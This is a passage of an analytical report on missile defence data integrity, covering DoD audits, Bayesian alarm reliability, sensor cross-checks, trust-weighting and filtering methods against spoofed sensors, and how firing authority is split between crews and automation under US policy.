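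In March 2018, the DoD Inspector General published *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations*, a report on seven contractor sites. According to HSToday, auditors found systemic weaknesses in how the sites controlled network access, managed known vulnerabilities and reviewed audit logs.

That December, the DoD Inspector General published a second report, *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018), which examined five of the 104 military facilities that managed technical information about the missile defence system. Three of the five had not dealt with known network vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Poor Security Could Leave U.S. Defenseless Against Missile Attacks* (2018), and the auditors also found gaps in intrusion detection. CSIS's *DoD Audit Finds Cybersecurity Failures in BMDS* adds that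 facilities had failed to encrypt technical information and to use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Some of these problems had reportedly come to light several years earlier.

The December audit covered only classified networks, which weakens one of the students' assumptions. They considered a network attack fairly unlikely because most battle management aids have no internet connection. Isolation makes an outside attack harder, but it does not stop an insider, whom the students separately rated as a high risk.

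Both audits covered technical information, such as engineering data, algorithms and source code. They did not examine live data from radars and satellites, so they provide no evidence that anyone has altered a track. For a learned component, the technical information would include the training data and the classifier itself. An intruder could copy these to find out which objects the classifier gets wrong, or alter them to introduce errors before the system entered service.

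The Inspector General recommended that the facilities' chief information officers correct the weaknesses. The audit describes conditions in 2018 and does not show which repairs followed. iTnews' *Crossfire over slack cyber security at US anti-missile system* notes that the five facilities were not a statistical sample, so their results cannot be used to estimate how secure the other 99 were.

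## Judging whether an alarm is true and building the cross-checks

Checking a doubtful report against other live data takes time. How much evidence a crew needs before acting depends on how often its equipment gives false alarms, how often anyone attacks, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack once an alarm has sounded:

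P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(alarm) is the probability of any alarm, real or false. The easiest way to apply the rule is to count both kinds over a long period.

Take a warning satellite with some illustrative figures. It records 1,000 ambiguous events a year, and its software wrongly reports 1 in 10,000 of them as an attack. A real attack comes once a century, and the satellite detects 99 per cent of attacks. Over a century it gives 10 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 real ones. The chance that an alarm is real is:

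0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 0.09, or 9 per cent

Harmless events outnumber attacks by 100,000 to 1, so ten of every eleven alarms are false even though the software correctly classifies 9,999 of every 10,000 harmless events.

The number of events is realistic. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* notes that the American satellites also detect explosions, fires and plane crashes, and supply data on thousands of non-missile events a year. The assumed false-alarm rate is probably too low. Hart and Goldwater's counts for 1979 and early 1980 give about one threat assessment conference for every 1,000 missile display conferences, though computer faults caused half of the threat assessment conferences. At that rate, only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

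The attack rate is the least reliable of the figures. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that the evidence behind such probabilities may be so thin that they are "fuzzy". If a real attack came once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100, the 9 per cent would fall to 1 per cent. The calculation is therefore better for comparing designs than for telling an officer the odds during an actual alarm.

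An officer would also start from a higher attack rate in a crisis. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) recommends updating the estimate after each signal and using the result as the starting point for the next update. This method works only if each signal brings new information.

### A second sensor, and a cause that affects both

Suppose a radar checks every alarm from the satellite. The radar detects 99 per cent of real attacks and confirms 1 per cent of the satellite's false alarms. If the two sensors err independently, the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises to about 91 per cent.

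Now suppose some shared cause makes the radar repeat 10 per cent of the satellite's false alarms. The radar still confirms 1 per cent of the rest, so it confirms 10.9 per cent of all the false alarms.

| Evidence | Real alarms per century | False alarms per century | Chance the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alone | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| Satellite and radar, independent errors | 0.98 | 0.1 | 91% |
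| Satellite and radar, 10% of errors shared | 0.98 | 1.09 | 47% |

The low figure in the last row is due almost entirely to the shared cause. A radar that made no errors of its own would raise the 47 per cent only to about 50. Adding a third sensor affected by the same cause would do no better, but a third sensor free of it, also wrong 1 time in 100, would raise the figure to 99 per cent. Money spent on a more accurate radar is therefore largely wasted until engineers have dealt with the shared cause.

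The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *nc3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 analysis by Carter, who thought redundant nuclear-warning sensors were very unlikely to give false reports on the same day unless they shared a way of failing.

The 10 per cent is almost impossible to measure in service. The satellite in the example gives one false alarm a decade, so engineers would need 300 years to collect 30 of them and see how many the radar repeated. Election forecasters have a milder version of this problem. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election that depended on how polling errors in one state were correlated with errors in another. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs, and there was far too little data to estimate them all, so the forecasters had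 to make strong assumptions. Some were wrong, and the forecasters noticed some of the problems only after publishing, when certain predictions looked implausible.

Missile defence engineers will rarely get such a hint, so they have to look for shared causes by tracing each sensor's clock, power supply, network, processing software and threat database, and checking whether any two sensors depend on the same one.

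If the crew acts only when two sensors agree, it also misses more attacks, 2 per cent instead of 1. Accepting agreement between any two of three sensors cuts the misses to about 0.03 per cent if the sensors fail independently, but false reports can then match in any of three pairs instead of just one.

### Wartime, and the cost of each mistake

In a war, alarms from the same equipment are far more believable. Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026) reported that Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 Iranian ballistic missiles and drones by June 2026. On one day in May, air defences in the United Arab Emirates dealt with 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and four drones, according to the defence ministry's count in Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026).

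A cross-check is still needed when attacks are frequent. Suppose a sensor faces 12 real missiles and 1,000 harmless events in a day. With the satellite's error rates, it would give an average of 11.9 real alarms and 0.1 false ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms would be real. But debris, interference and friendly aircraft make errors more common in war. If the sensor wrongly reported 1 harmless event in 100, it would give 10 false alarms that day, and only 54 per cent of its alarms would be real.

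The cost of each mistake matters as well. Let *F* again be the loss from firing at something harmless and *M* the loss from failing to engage a real threat. Combining the earlier rule for when to fire with Bayes' rule gives the evidence a crew needs:

required strength of evidence = (*F* / *M*) × number of harmless events for each attack

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of the alarm if the attack is real, divided by its probability if the event is harmless. For the satellite it is 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900. An independent radar multiplies this by 99, to about 980,000. The radar with the shared cause multiplies the satellite's ratio by only 9, to about 90,000.

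| Relative losses | Needed in peacetime (100,000 harmless events per attack) | Needed in wartime (83 per attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a threat is ten times worse | 10,000 | 8 |
| Both mistakes are equally bad | 100,000 | 83 |
| Firing at something harmless is ten times worse | 1,000,000 | 830 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, the satellite alone gives far too little evidence in peacetime. The independent pair gives more than enough, and the pair with the shared cause gives slightly too little. In the wartime column, one sensor with the satellite's error rates gives enough evidence in every row.

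The evidence needed to accept an alarm as true changes by a factor of 1,200 between peace and war, so no fixed threshold can suit both. Commanders have to change the threshold, and they will often do so late. For example, the first missile of a war arrives under peacetime settings, and the system may still be on wartime settings when the first airliner appears after a ceasefire.

The threshold should also depend on the action. Weak evidence justifies a step that takes little effort and that the crew can actually undo, such as pointing another radar at an object. Readying a launcher usually qualifies, but in 2003 a Patriot officer meant only to ready his launchers, and one of them fired. SAC's practice of alerting bomber crews on any warning fits this rule. In talking points from 1980, published by the National Security Archive, Pentagon officials called the practice a necessary consequence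 of keeping the bombers on the ground.

### Checks on the data

#### Physical law

The simplest check is whether an object could move as its track indicates. Above the atmosphere, gravity determines how much a coasting object slows as it climbs and speeds up as it falls. An object travelling at 7 kilometres a second at a height of 300 kilometres must slow by about 130 metres a second as it climbs to 400 kilometres. If the track shows a constant speed, the object is under power, a sensor has an error, or the software has mixed up two objects.

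This check takes almost no time and needs no training data. However, a real weapon that manoeuvres also breaks the rule, so software that deleted every track with an odd path would delete some real threats. The software should flag such a track and keep following it. The check also cannot detect false data that obeys the laws of motion, such as data from a realistic simulated attack.

#### Different physics

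American missile warning has long paired satellites, which detect an engine's heat, with radars, which detect the object itself. Hart and Goldwater called this pairing a fundamental and critical part of the design, because sunlight can resemble an engine's heat on an infrared sensor but returns no radar echo.

Checking satellite warnings against radar causes delay. In their account, the radars facing north would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites. A short-range missile might land before the radars detect it.

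Two kinds of sensor can also stop being independent checks if their data passes through the same computers. In 1980 only the satellites and the radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four command posts. The other radars sent data only to NORAD, so an error in NORAD's computers could have corrupted their reports, and the other posts would have had no original data to check them against. A modern network has the same weakness wherever one fusion program processes every sensor's data before anyone else receives it.

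#### Authenticated messages

NORAD's cyclic redundancy check could catch accidental changes to a message, but anyone who altered the message deliberately could also recalculate the check. Message authentication prevents this by adding a secret key to the calculation, so someone without the key cannot produce a matching code. Including the time and a serial number in the message lets the receiver reject an old message that is sent again.

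The same method can help separate exercises from real warnings. If the exercise marker is part of the authenticated content, no program can drop it without invalidating the code. Exercise computers can also hold a different key, which live displays do not accept. This would not have been enough at NORAD in 1979, when the test ran on the live system's computers.

Like the redundancy check, authentication cannot show that a message's contents are true. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) assumes an attacker who already controls a sensor and holds valid keys, so every false message passes. Missing or expired keys can also cause errors. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded one set of identification codes, and a battery with an expired key might discard a true warning. The system should therefore show the crew any message that fails the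 check, marked as unconfirmed, rather than discard it.

#### Source records

Each track can carry a record of which sensors contributed, when each last measured the object, which program assigned the label, and whether anyone queried the object's IFF. With that record, software can detect that two reports came from the same measurement and count them once.

If the record is incomplete, fusion software can cautiously assume that the errors in different reports may be related. Suppose two reports each locate an object to within 100 metres. If their errors are independent, combining the reports reduces the estimated error to about 71 metres. If the software cannot tell whether they are independent, a method called covariance intersection keeps the estimated error at 100 metres. This avoids false confidence, but the larger uncertainty may delay a shot that better records would have allowed.

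Source records make messages longer, and older equipment may be unable to fill them in. They can also reveal how well a sensor works, which an ally may not want to share.

#### Unfamiliar inputs

In the earlier example, a familiar warhead and a strange object both got 94 per cent for "warhead", but their highest scores were 4 and −4 respectively. A simple detector could compare such scores with the usual range and flag the second object. It would miss some strange objects, because some networks also produce high scores for unfamiliar inputs.

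A more elaborate detector uses a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Engineers train the network only on normal data, so it rebuilds normal inputs well and strange ones badly, and a large rebuilding error marks an input as unfamiliar. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, describe the main gap in this approach, which is that an attacker can replace one plausible path with another without anything looking unfamiliar. The resulting position error can be as large as the distance between the two paths.

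When the detector flags an object as unfamiliar, the system should disregard the classifier's label and judge the object by its path and by data from other sensors. Treating unfamiliar objects as harmless would hide new enemy missiles, which are unfamiliar by definition and matter most. The extra checks take radar time. If the detector wrongly flags 1 in 100 familiar objects, a cloud of 500 familiar objects produces about five needless searches.

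### Weighting sources by trust

All these checks treat a source as good or bad at one moment. Hallyburton and Pajic, engineers at Duke University, instead designed the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE) to keep a running estimate of how far to trust each source. They designed it for cars and roadside sensors that share traffic data.

MATE describes trust in each source, and in each track, with two numbers. Roughly speaking, *α* counts the evidence in favour and *β* the evidence against. The trust estimate is *α* / (*α* + *β*), and it becomes more certain as the numbers grow. The method repeats these steps:

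1. **Start.** Engineers set initial values. A well-protected sensor can begin with high trust, and a new one with great uncertainty.
2. **Age.** The method gradually weakens old evidence, since an attack can begin at any time.
3. **Compare.** For each source, MATE works out which tracked objects it should be able to see, allowing for obstructions. A source that reports a track supports it, and one that should have reported it but did not counts against it. An object outside its view has no effect.
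4. **Update.** A trusted source changes the track's numbers more than a distrusted one. The track's trust then changes the numbers of the sources that reported or missed it. Evidence against can count for more than evidence in favour, so that trust is slow to build and quick to lose.
5. **Combine.** Distrusted sources have less influence on each track's position. MATE flags distrusted tracks but keeps following them.

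In an invented example, three radars each start with *α* = 8 and *β* = 2, which gives each a trust of 0.8. Radar A reports a new object that B and C should also detect but do not. The object's track starts with *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, and negative evidence counts three times as much as positive evidence. Radar A therefore adds 0.8 to the track's *α*, while radars B and C each add 3 × 0.8 to its *β*.

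track trust = 1.8 / (1.8 + 5.8) ≈ 0.24

The doubtful track then lowers trust in radar A, which reported it, from 0.8 to about 0.66, while trust in B and C barely changes.

This is the right result if A is faulty. But the arithmetic would be the same if A were working and B and C shared a fault, and the result would then count against the only working radar. MATE measures agreement, which is good evidence of truth only when errors are independent.

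#### What the tests found

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE at simulated road junctions, each with four sources. Their error measure combined wrong positions with missing and surplus objects.

In the first test, one source reported stationary objects that did not exist, and MATE removed 94 per cent of the error they had added to the combined picture. In the second, two of the four sources reported false moving objects, and the reduction averaged 76 per cent. In the third, one source failed to report two real objects. The combined picture hardly changed, because other sources detected the objects, but MATE quickly identified the bad source.

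These results show that the method can work in simulation with half the sources compromised. The researchers added the attacks to recorded scenes afterwards, so the attackers could not respond to the defence. They acknowledge that coordinated false data from several sources could defeat the method, that it cannot check an object that only one source detects, and that they have not proved that its estimates always converge on the right answer. They also assume that the computer combining the data is secure.

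The comparison step would be much harder in missile defence than on roads. On a road, MATE can work out from a sensor's own data whether a wall or a lorry blocks its view. A radar may miss an object in plain view because the object reflects too little energy. Detection range varies with the fourth root of an object's radar reflectivity, so an object that reflects a sixteenth as much is visible only half as far. The defender may not know how reflective a new warhead is, and could wrongly penalise the only radar powerful enough to detect it. Long stretches of a missile's flight may also be within range of only one radar, which leaves MATE with nothing to compare.

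*Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026) also cites work by Hallyburton and Pajic on trust among networked aircraft. This setting is closer to missile defence, though still quite different from it.

### Removing attacked sensors with a learned filter

Fang and colleagues doubt that a sensor's history helps, because the attacker they consider can switch to different sensors at every moment. They instead judge each reading separately and remove the bad ones.

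The system first runs a detector for unfamiliar data. A second learned component then uses earlier readings that passed the checks to predict what a healthy sensor should read now. The simple version discards any reading whose deviation from the prediction is larger than that of 99.9 per cent of healthy readings in training. An attacker who knows this can keep false values just inside the limit, so a stricter version also checks whether too many sensors deviate by similar amounts and removes the excess.

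The researchers tested the filter on simulated vehicle routes with up to 50 position sensors, as many as 40 of them under attack. Against attackers who did not know how the filter worked, the simple version was as accurate, to the precision reported, as an ideal estimator that used only the sensors not under attack. The next table shows the errors against attackers who did know, as multiples of the error that 50 healthy sensors would give without any filter.

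| Version of the filter | Error with no attack | Worst error with 40 of 50 sensors attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.0 | 37 |
| Stricter, mild setting | 1.8 | 20 |
| Stricter, medium setting | 2.3 | 8 |
| Stricter, severe setting | 3.2 | 4 |

The strictest filter limits the worst-case error well, but it discards so many good readings that the error in normal operation more than triples. That increase could be acceptable for a radar whose normal error is far smaller than an interceptor can tolerate, but too large for one that is barely accurate enough. An attack that got small errors past the medium setting for 300,000 time steps also roughly tripled the error, because the false readings affected later predictions.

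The filter works even when 40 of 50 sensors are bad, which is impressive because methods that rely on a majority fail well before that. It does this by using the object's past path. A missile that has just appeared has no past path, and if the first readings are false, the predictions start from a false position. The researchers also gave each sensor independent noise, so their tests didn't include errors that share an accidental cause. A missile defence also has only a handful of sensors on one object, which would make it hard to notice that too many of them deviate in similar ways.

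MATE seems better suited to a network where one station may be faulty for hours, and the learned filter to a large group of similar sensors. Neither can help with a track that depends on one radar.

### When two learned components count as one

Suppose a battery uses two classifiers from different companies, each of which misclassifies 5 per cent of objects. If their errors were independent, both would misclassify the same object in 0.25 per cent of cases. But if the second is wrong in 60 per cent of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 3 per cent of cases, twelve times as many.

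Two classifiers trained on the same data can easily make the same mistakes. If the data contains no examples of a certain warhead, neither classifier learns to recognise it. If someone labelled a rocket stage as a warhead, both learn the mistake. Giving the classifiers different internal designs does not supply the missing examples or correct the label.

Two checks that share data count as separate checks against a programming mistake or a failed processor that affects only one of them, but as a single check against a gap in the shared data. In the peacetime example, a checker that repeated 60 per cent of the satellite's errors would raise the chance that an alarm is real only from 9 to 14 per cent.

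The sources in Hallyburton and Pajic's tests were not fully independent, because they all found objects with the same type of network, trained on data from the same simulator, although cars and raised roadside sensors used different trained versions. If the networks had failed to recognise some kind of vehicle, several sources could have missed it together, and MATE would have treated their agreement as evidence that no vehicle was there.

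Engineers should therefore count two classifiers that share training data as one check until tests show otherwise. The tests should measure how often the second classifier is wrong when the first is wrong, using objects that differ from the training data. Agreement on familiar objects is weak evidence that the classifiers fail independently, because both are usually right about those objects. A better second check measures something else, such as the object's path, or uses a classifier trained on data that another team collected and labelled.

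A detector for unfamiliar inputs is a partial exception. It can share the classifier's training data because its task is to flag objects outside that data. But it does not protect against wrong labels, because it treats mislabelled objects in that data as familiar.

### When the sources still disagree

Missile defence lacks the safe state that many machines have. A railway signal that loses power can show red, and a stopped train harms nobody. Holding fire is safe if the object is an airliner but may be disastrous if it is a warhead.

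The choice between firing and waiting depends on how much the delay reduces the chance of interception. Suppose an object has a 47 per cent chance of being a missile. The battery can fire two interceptors now, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, or take another look that will show whether the object is a missile but leave time for only one interceptor. If it is a missile, waiting raises the chance that it gets through from 4 to 20 per cent.

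expected loss from waiting = 0.47 × 0.16 × *M* ≈ 0.075 *M*

expected loss from firing now = 0.53 × *F*

Firing now is better if *M* is more than about seven times *F*. The ratio is far higher than that when waiting risks a nuclear strike and firing risks only a wasted interceptor, and far lower when waiting risks a small missile hitting an empty runway and firing risks shooting down an airliner.

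While there is time, the best response is to seek more data from a sensor that does not share the suspected fault. The crew can ready its launchers in the meantime.

Reducing automation means that software that was allowed to fire on its own now needs human approval. This helps if a person can obtain evidence that the software lacks, for example by calling air traffic control. If the crew's display shows only the disputed track, requiring their approval adds little except delay.

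A third fallback is to use simpler rules. The battery could ignore the classifier and engage any object that its own radar has measured moving faster than any aircraft, if the object is heading for the defended area. This rule depends on fewer inputs and is easier to check, but it will waste interceptors on rocket stages and will not stop a slow cruise missile.

Commanders should choose the defaults before an attack. For the fictional battery beside a city and its airport, they might look like this.

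| Disagreement | While time remains | At the last useful moment to fire |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier gives a low score, but the battery's radar shows a fast object heading for the city | Keep tracking it; use the simpler rule | Fire |
| The classifier labels an object a missile, but its speed and height fit an aircraft | Query its IFF; call air traffic control | Hold fire, unless headquarters has confirmed an attack by similar missiles |
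| A distant radar reports a missile that the battery's working radar should see but does not | Ask a third sensor; ready the launchers | Hold fire near air routes; otherwise fire if a third sensor confirms it |
| A warning fails authentication | Compare it with direct sensor data | Follow the direct data |

Holding fire remains a gamble in the second and third rows, and commanders have to accept that openly when they set the rule.

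Fallback modes also add a new way for the system to fail. An enemy who cannot make it fire at the wrong object may still create enough disagreement between data sources to push it into a slower mode before an attack. Designers can limit this by restricting only the functions that depend on the disputed source, so that one suspect radar does not slow every battery. The system also has to show the crew which mode it is in, and should not return to automatic firing until someone has confirmed the change.

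## Dividing the decision between people and the machine

A person has to confirm a battery's return to automatic firing and approve its shots while it is in a slower mode. How well people do either job depends first on how much time they have. The sensors, the software and the interceptor's flight take up much of the incoming missile's flight time, and people have only the remainder in which to decide.

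### A time budget for two missiles

The budget below uses round, illustrative numbers. Jones and colleagues built their model similarly, dividing the time a threat allows among the steps of an engagement. They listed the timing of human decisions as a subject for future work.

The intercontinental missile flies for 30 minutes. Satellites detect it in the first minute, but no radar detects it until minute 8, and sorting the warhead from the debris takes until minute 10. An interceptor has to reach the warhead by minute 26. An interceptor launched early flies for 8 minutes to a distant intercept point, and one launched late flies for 5 minutes to a nearer point.

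The short-range missile covers 300 kilometres in about five minutes. A satellite may warn the battery early, but the battery's own radar first detects the missile 59 seconds before impact, when it is 100 kilometres away and approaching at 1.7 kilometres a second. The interceptor averages 1 kilometre a second and has to hit the missile at least 15 kilometres from the battery.

| Step | Intercontinental missile (since launch) | Short-range missile (since radar detection) |
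|---|---|---|
| Track and label ready | Minute 10 | 10 seconds |
| Interceptor ready to launch | Minute 10 | 15 seconds |
| Latest useful launch | Minute 21 | 35 seconds |
| Latest useful interception | Minute 26 | 50 seconds |
| Impact | Minute 30 | 59 seconds |
| Time left for a person | 11 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Time left if a second shot is to follow a miss | 2 minutes | None |

The time in the last row is so short for the intercontinental missile because the crew must know by minute 21 whether the first shot worked. The first interceptor has to leave by minute 12, since its flight takes eight minutes and assessing the result takes one. Keeping a second shot in reserve therefore gives the crew nine fewer minutes to decide. The crew could instead fire two interceptors together at minute 21, but that would use two from a small stock when one might have been enough.

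There is no such choice against the short-range missile. Even if the battery fired the moment it was ready, the first interception would happen about 28 kilometres away. After five seconds of assessment, a second interceptor would meet the missile only 7 kilometres from the battery, which is too close. The battery therefore has to fire its interceptors together, which leaves a person only one decision to make.

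In 20 seconds, a trained operator who needs five seconds to find and read each item could check four things: whether the battery's own radar measured the object's speed, where the object will land, whether anyone queried its IFF, and whether a second sensor supports the track. The operator would not have time to telephone air traffic control. In two minutes, an officer could compare satellite and radar data, confirm that both sensors are working, and ask one other command post whether it has the same picture. Eleven minutes is enough time for officers to hold a conference. In November 1979, officers took about six minutes to reject NORAD's false attack warning, which is within the eleven-minute limit but too long for the two-minute one.

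These figures are for one missile. If ten short-range missiles arrive together, the operator has two seconds for each. An orbital interceptor that attacks during boost leaves even less time. If the engines burn for four minutes, tracking takes one minute and the interceptor flies for two, one minute remains to decide about all the missiles in the attack.

Automation elsewhere in the chain can return some of this time. Defense One (2025) described planning slides for Golden Dome that cited communication lags between today's sensors, command posts and weapons as a problem. In a panel recorded in the Reagan Foundation's *Defending the Homeland*, a speaker told General Guetlein that his job was to give the president more time and options. In the short-range example, halving the time for tracking and labelling would give the operator 25 seconds instead of 20. But if a learned classifier saves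 those five seconds, the operator also has to check its label.

### Approval, veto and rules set in advance

Militaries can share the decision in three main ways, which differ most in what happens when the crew does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the crew does nothing | Error it guards against | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot | No launch | Firing at a friendly or non-existent object | Missing a real missile because the crew is slow, overloaded or doubtful |
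| A person can veto within a time limit | Launch | Missing a missile because nobody responds | Firing at a harmless object because nobody objects in time |
| Automatic fire under rules set in advance | Launch, if the object meets the rules | Delay, overload and panic | Firing at anything that meets the rules by mistake |

Approval and veto can use the same software and screen. The wartime sensor in the earlier example gave about 12 real alarms and 10 false ones in a day. If the crew judges correctly whenever it responds, but fails to respond in time to one alarm in ten, approval leaves an average of 1.2 real missiles unengaged that day, while under veto the battery fires at an average of one harmless object. In peacetime nearly every alarm is false, so approval would leave almost no real missiles unengaged, and nearly all of a veto system's unchecked launches would be at harmless objects.

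Automatic fire moves human judgement earlier, to when commanders write the rules. Long-established systems such as the Phalanx gun on warships, Aegis and Patriot can all engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot, as ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out. A good rule can also restrain a frightened crew. For example, a system allowed to fire only at objects faster than any aircraft would not have fired on Iran Air Flight 655. But a flawed rule repeats its error at every battery that uses it, and the criteria that misidentified the Tornado in 2003 were part of Patriot's software.

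Large attacks suit a mixed arrangement in which a person decides once whether the attack is real and software then assigns interceptors to missiles. The person spends the available minutes on a question about which they may have separate evidence, and the software does a calculation that no crew could do by hand. The drawback is that one wrong decision can waste every interceptor, as it would have if an officer using this arrangement had accepted NORAD's 1,400 simulated missiles as real in 1979.

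### Patriot and Aegis: similar machines, different habits

The console mode only partly determines who makes the decision. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the US Army's handling of Patriot with the US Navy's handling of Aegis.

Patriot and Aegis offer nearly the same choices. Crews can identify tracks by hand or let the software do it. Aegis's "Auto SM" and "Auto-Special" settings match Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

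In guidance from 2002, the Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and warned that ballistic missiles leave very little time for a decision. Patriot crews trained largely through drills. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and taught them in its training material that equipment fails. They could identify tracks by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

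Operators of similar systems have both trusted wrong output and missed correct output. In 2003, some Patriot engagements of friendly aircraft happened in semi-automatic mode, with a person confirming a track that the system had misidentified. The console required approval, and the Army had trained its crews to give it. In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* had accurate altitude data but acted on its own mistaken reports.

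That contrast is good evidence that approval by a person does not produce one predictable result, but weaker evidence that doctrine caused the difference. Kahn and colleagues compare two Army accidents with one Navy accident 15 years earlier, and the *Vincennes* crew was in a gun battle at the time. The Navy manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from *Vincennes* rather than the training its crew received.

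The manual also warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. If time is short, though, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew with only 20 seconds to decide therefore ends up firing whether or not it trusts its IFF.

Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations review their policies whenever the technology changes. Every retraining of a learned component is such a change, because the new version may fail on different objects and leave the crew with outdated expectations about when to trust it.

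### Guetlein's sliding scale

On 14 September 2026, Guetlein said that Golden Dome's command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. As the threat accelerates, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Gopalaswamy and Dant quote both remarks in their October 2026 essay.

The principle is sound, since waiting for approval becomes more dangerous as the number of real missiles rises. Gopalaswamy and Dant accept it, but object that Guetlein has described an adjustable level of autonomy without deciding who sets it. They ask who determines that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system then handles on its own, and which it refuses. They also ask what the system does with a track that could be a launch or a cloud of debris.

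Two examples show why authority and identification matter even when sensors work. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Personnel there detected the drones but could not establish their intent, and nobody at the base had the authority to act. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three US soldiers. More automation might have sped up the response at Tower 22, but a system that could not tell the two drones apart might have shot down the friendly one and still missed the attacker.

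Another weakness of a sliding scale is that the automatic mode would first run for real during a serious attack, when the data are worst. Crews would have spent peacetime approving shots in exercises and would have little experience supervising a system that fires by itself. Engineers could at least run the automatic mode in the background during peacetime, disconnected from the launchers, and record what it would have fired at.

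#### If an adversary learns the trigger

Gopalaswamy and Dant also consider an adversary who has learned what moves the slider. Such an adversary could make the threat look worse than it is, so that the defence switches to automatic fire while friendly and civilian aircraft are still flying. It could also keep an attack below the trigger, so that the defence stays in its slow mode. The evidence needed to justify firing differed by a factor of 1,200 between the earlier peacetime and wartime examples, so an adversary who controls the switch between the two settings can do more harm than one who inserts a single false track.

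Keeping the trigger secret helps, but an opponent can look for clues in how the defence reacts to tests, exercises and small attacks. Requiring several independent sensors to agree makes a false trigger harder to produce, but it also delays a real one. Asking a person to confirm the change adds delay too, which is tolerable if the person confirms it once, early in a crisis, rather than during the last 20 seconds of a missile's flight.

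Commanders can also limit the damage from a false trigger by restricting automatic fire to objects moving faster than any aircraft. A battery that switches to automatic fire by mistake may waste interceptors but is much less likely to kill people on an airliner.

### The case for speed and the case against nominal approval

Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, goes further than Guetlein. She argues that defending against hypersonic salvos and massed missile attacks requires fully autonomous command and control (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

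The time available for a decision supports full autonomy for interceptors in orbit and for defence against large raids. It does not support full autonomy against one or two intercontinental missiles in midcourse, when a person may have between two and eleven minutes to decide. Golden Dome's first stage, which relies on existing weapons, is meant partly for attacks of that size. The strongest argument for full autonomy therefore applies to equipment that is not yet in service.

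An essay in The Space Review on the allocation of sensors, communications and other space resources also favours decisions at machine speed, because no process with a person at each step could keep up. But it warns that software following rules set months earlier can make decisions of national importance before any accountable person can reconstruct them. People then control only what they specified in advance, so an omission in the rules is as serious as a bad decision during the attack.

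Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that giving a person no function except approving a machine's actions is a design failure, because an operator who mostly does nothing loses attention and skill until real supervision is impossible. Hawley's research on Patriot and the experiments on automation bias support much of this.

The criticism is strongest when the person sees only the machine's answer. The officers in 1979 also spent most of their shifts waiting, but they had separate sensor data and enough time to use it.

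Removing human approval where it is useless would save a few seconds, but a person who cannot judge the first launch in time may still recognise a mistake and stop the next one. The cease-fire order in the *Gettysburg* shootdown took almost five minutes, so a system that fires automatically needs a halt command that works much faster and that several people can give.

According to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), the Army planned to begin redesigning these jobs by defining what operators do at each of their terminals. This is a sensible start, but the list would be more useful if it also included the errors each operator catches. Software could then take over the copying and sorting, and people could keep the tasks for which they have information the software lacks.

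### What US policy requires

US policy does not require a person to approve each shot. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders might satisfy the judgment requirement by choosing where, when and under what rules to switch such a weapon on.

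Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate these weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Michael Horowitz, then director of the responsible policy office, told Breaking Defense that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

The main extra requirement is a review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Two of the exemptions matter for missile defence. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or installation against attacks too fast or too numerous for normal control.

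The supervised automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot fit the second exemption when they defend a ship or a base against missiles. Golden Dome fits less easily, because an interceptor in orbit that protects a whole country is hard to describe as local defence. Keeping people fully in the loop during peacetime would not bring the interceptor under the first exemption either, if it could switch to automatic fire in war. On a plain reading, such a weapon would need the senior review.

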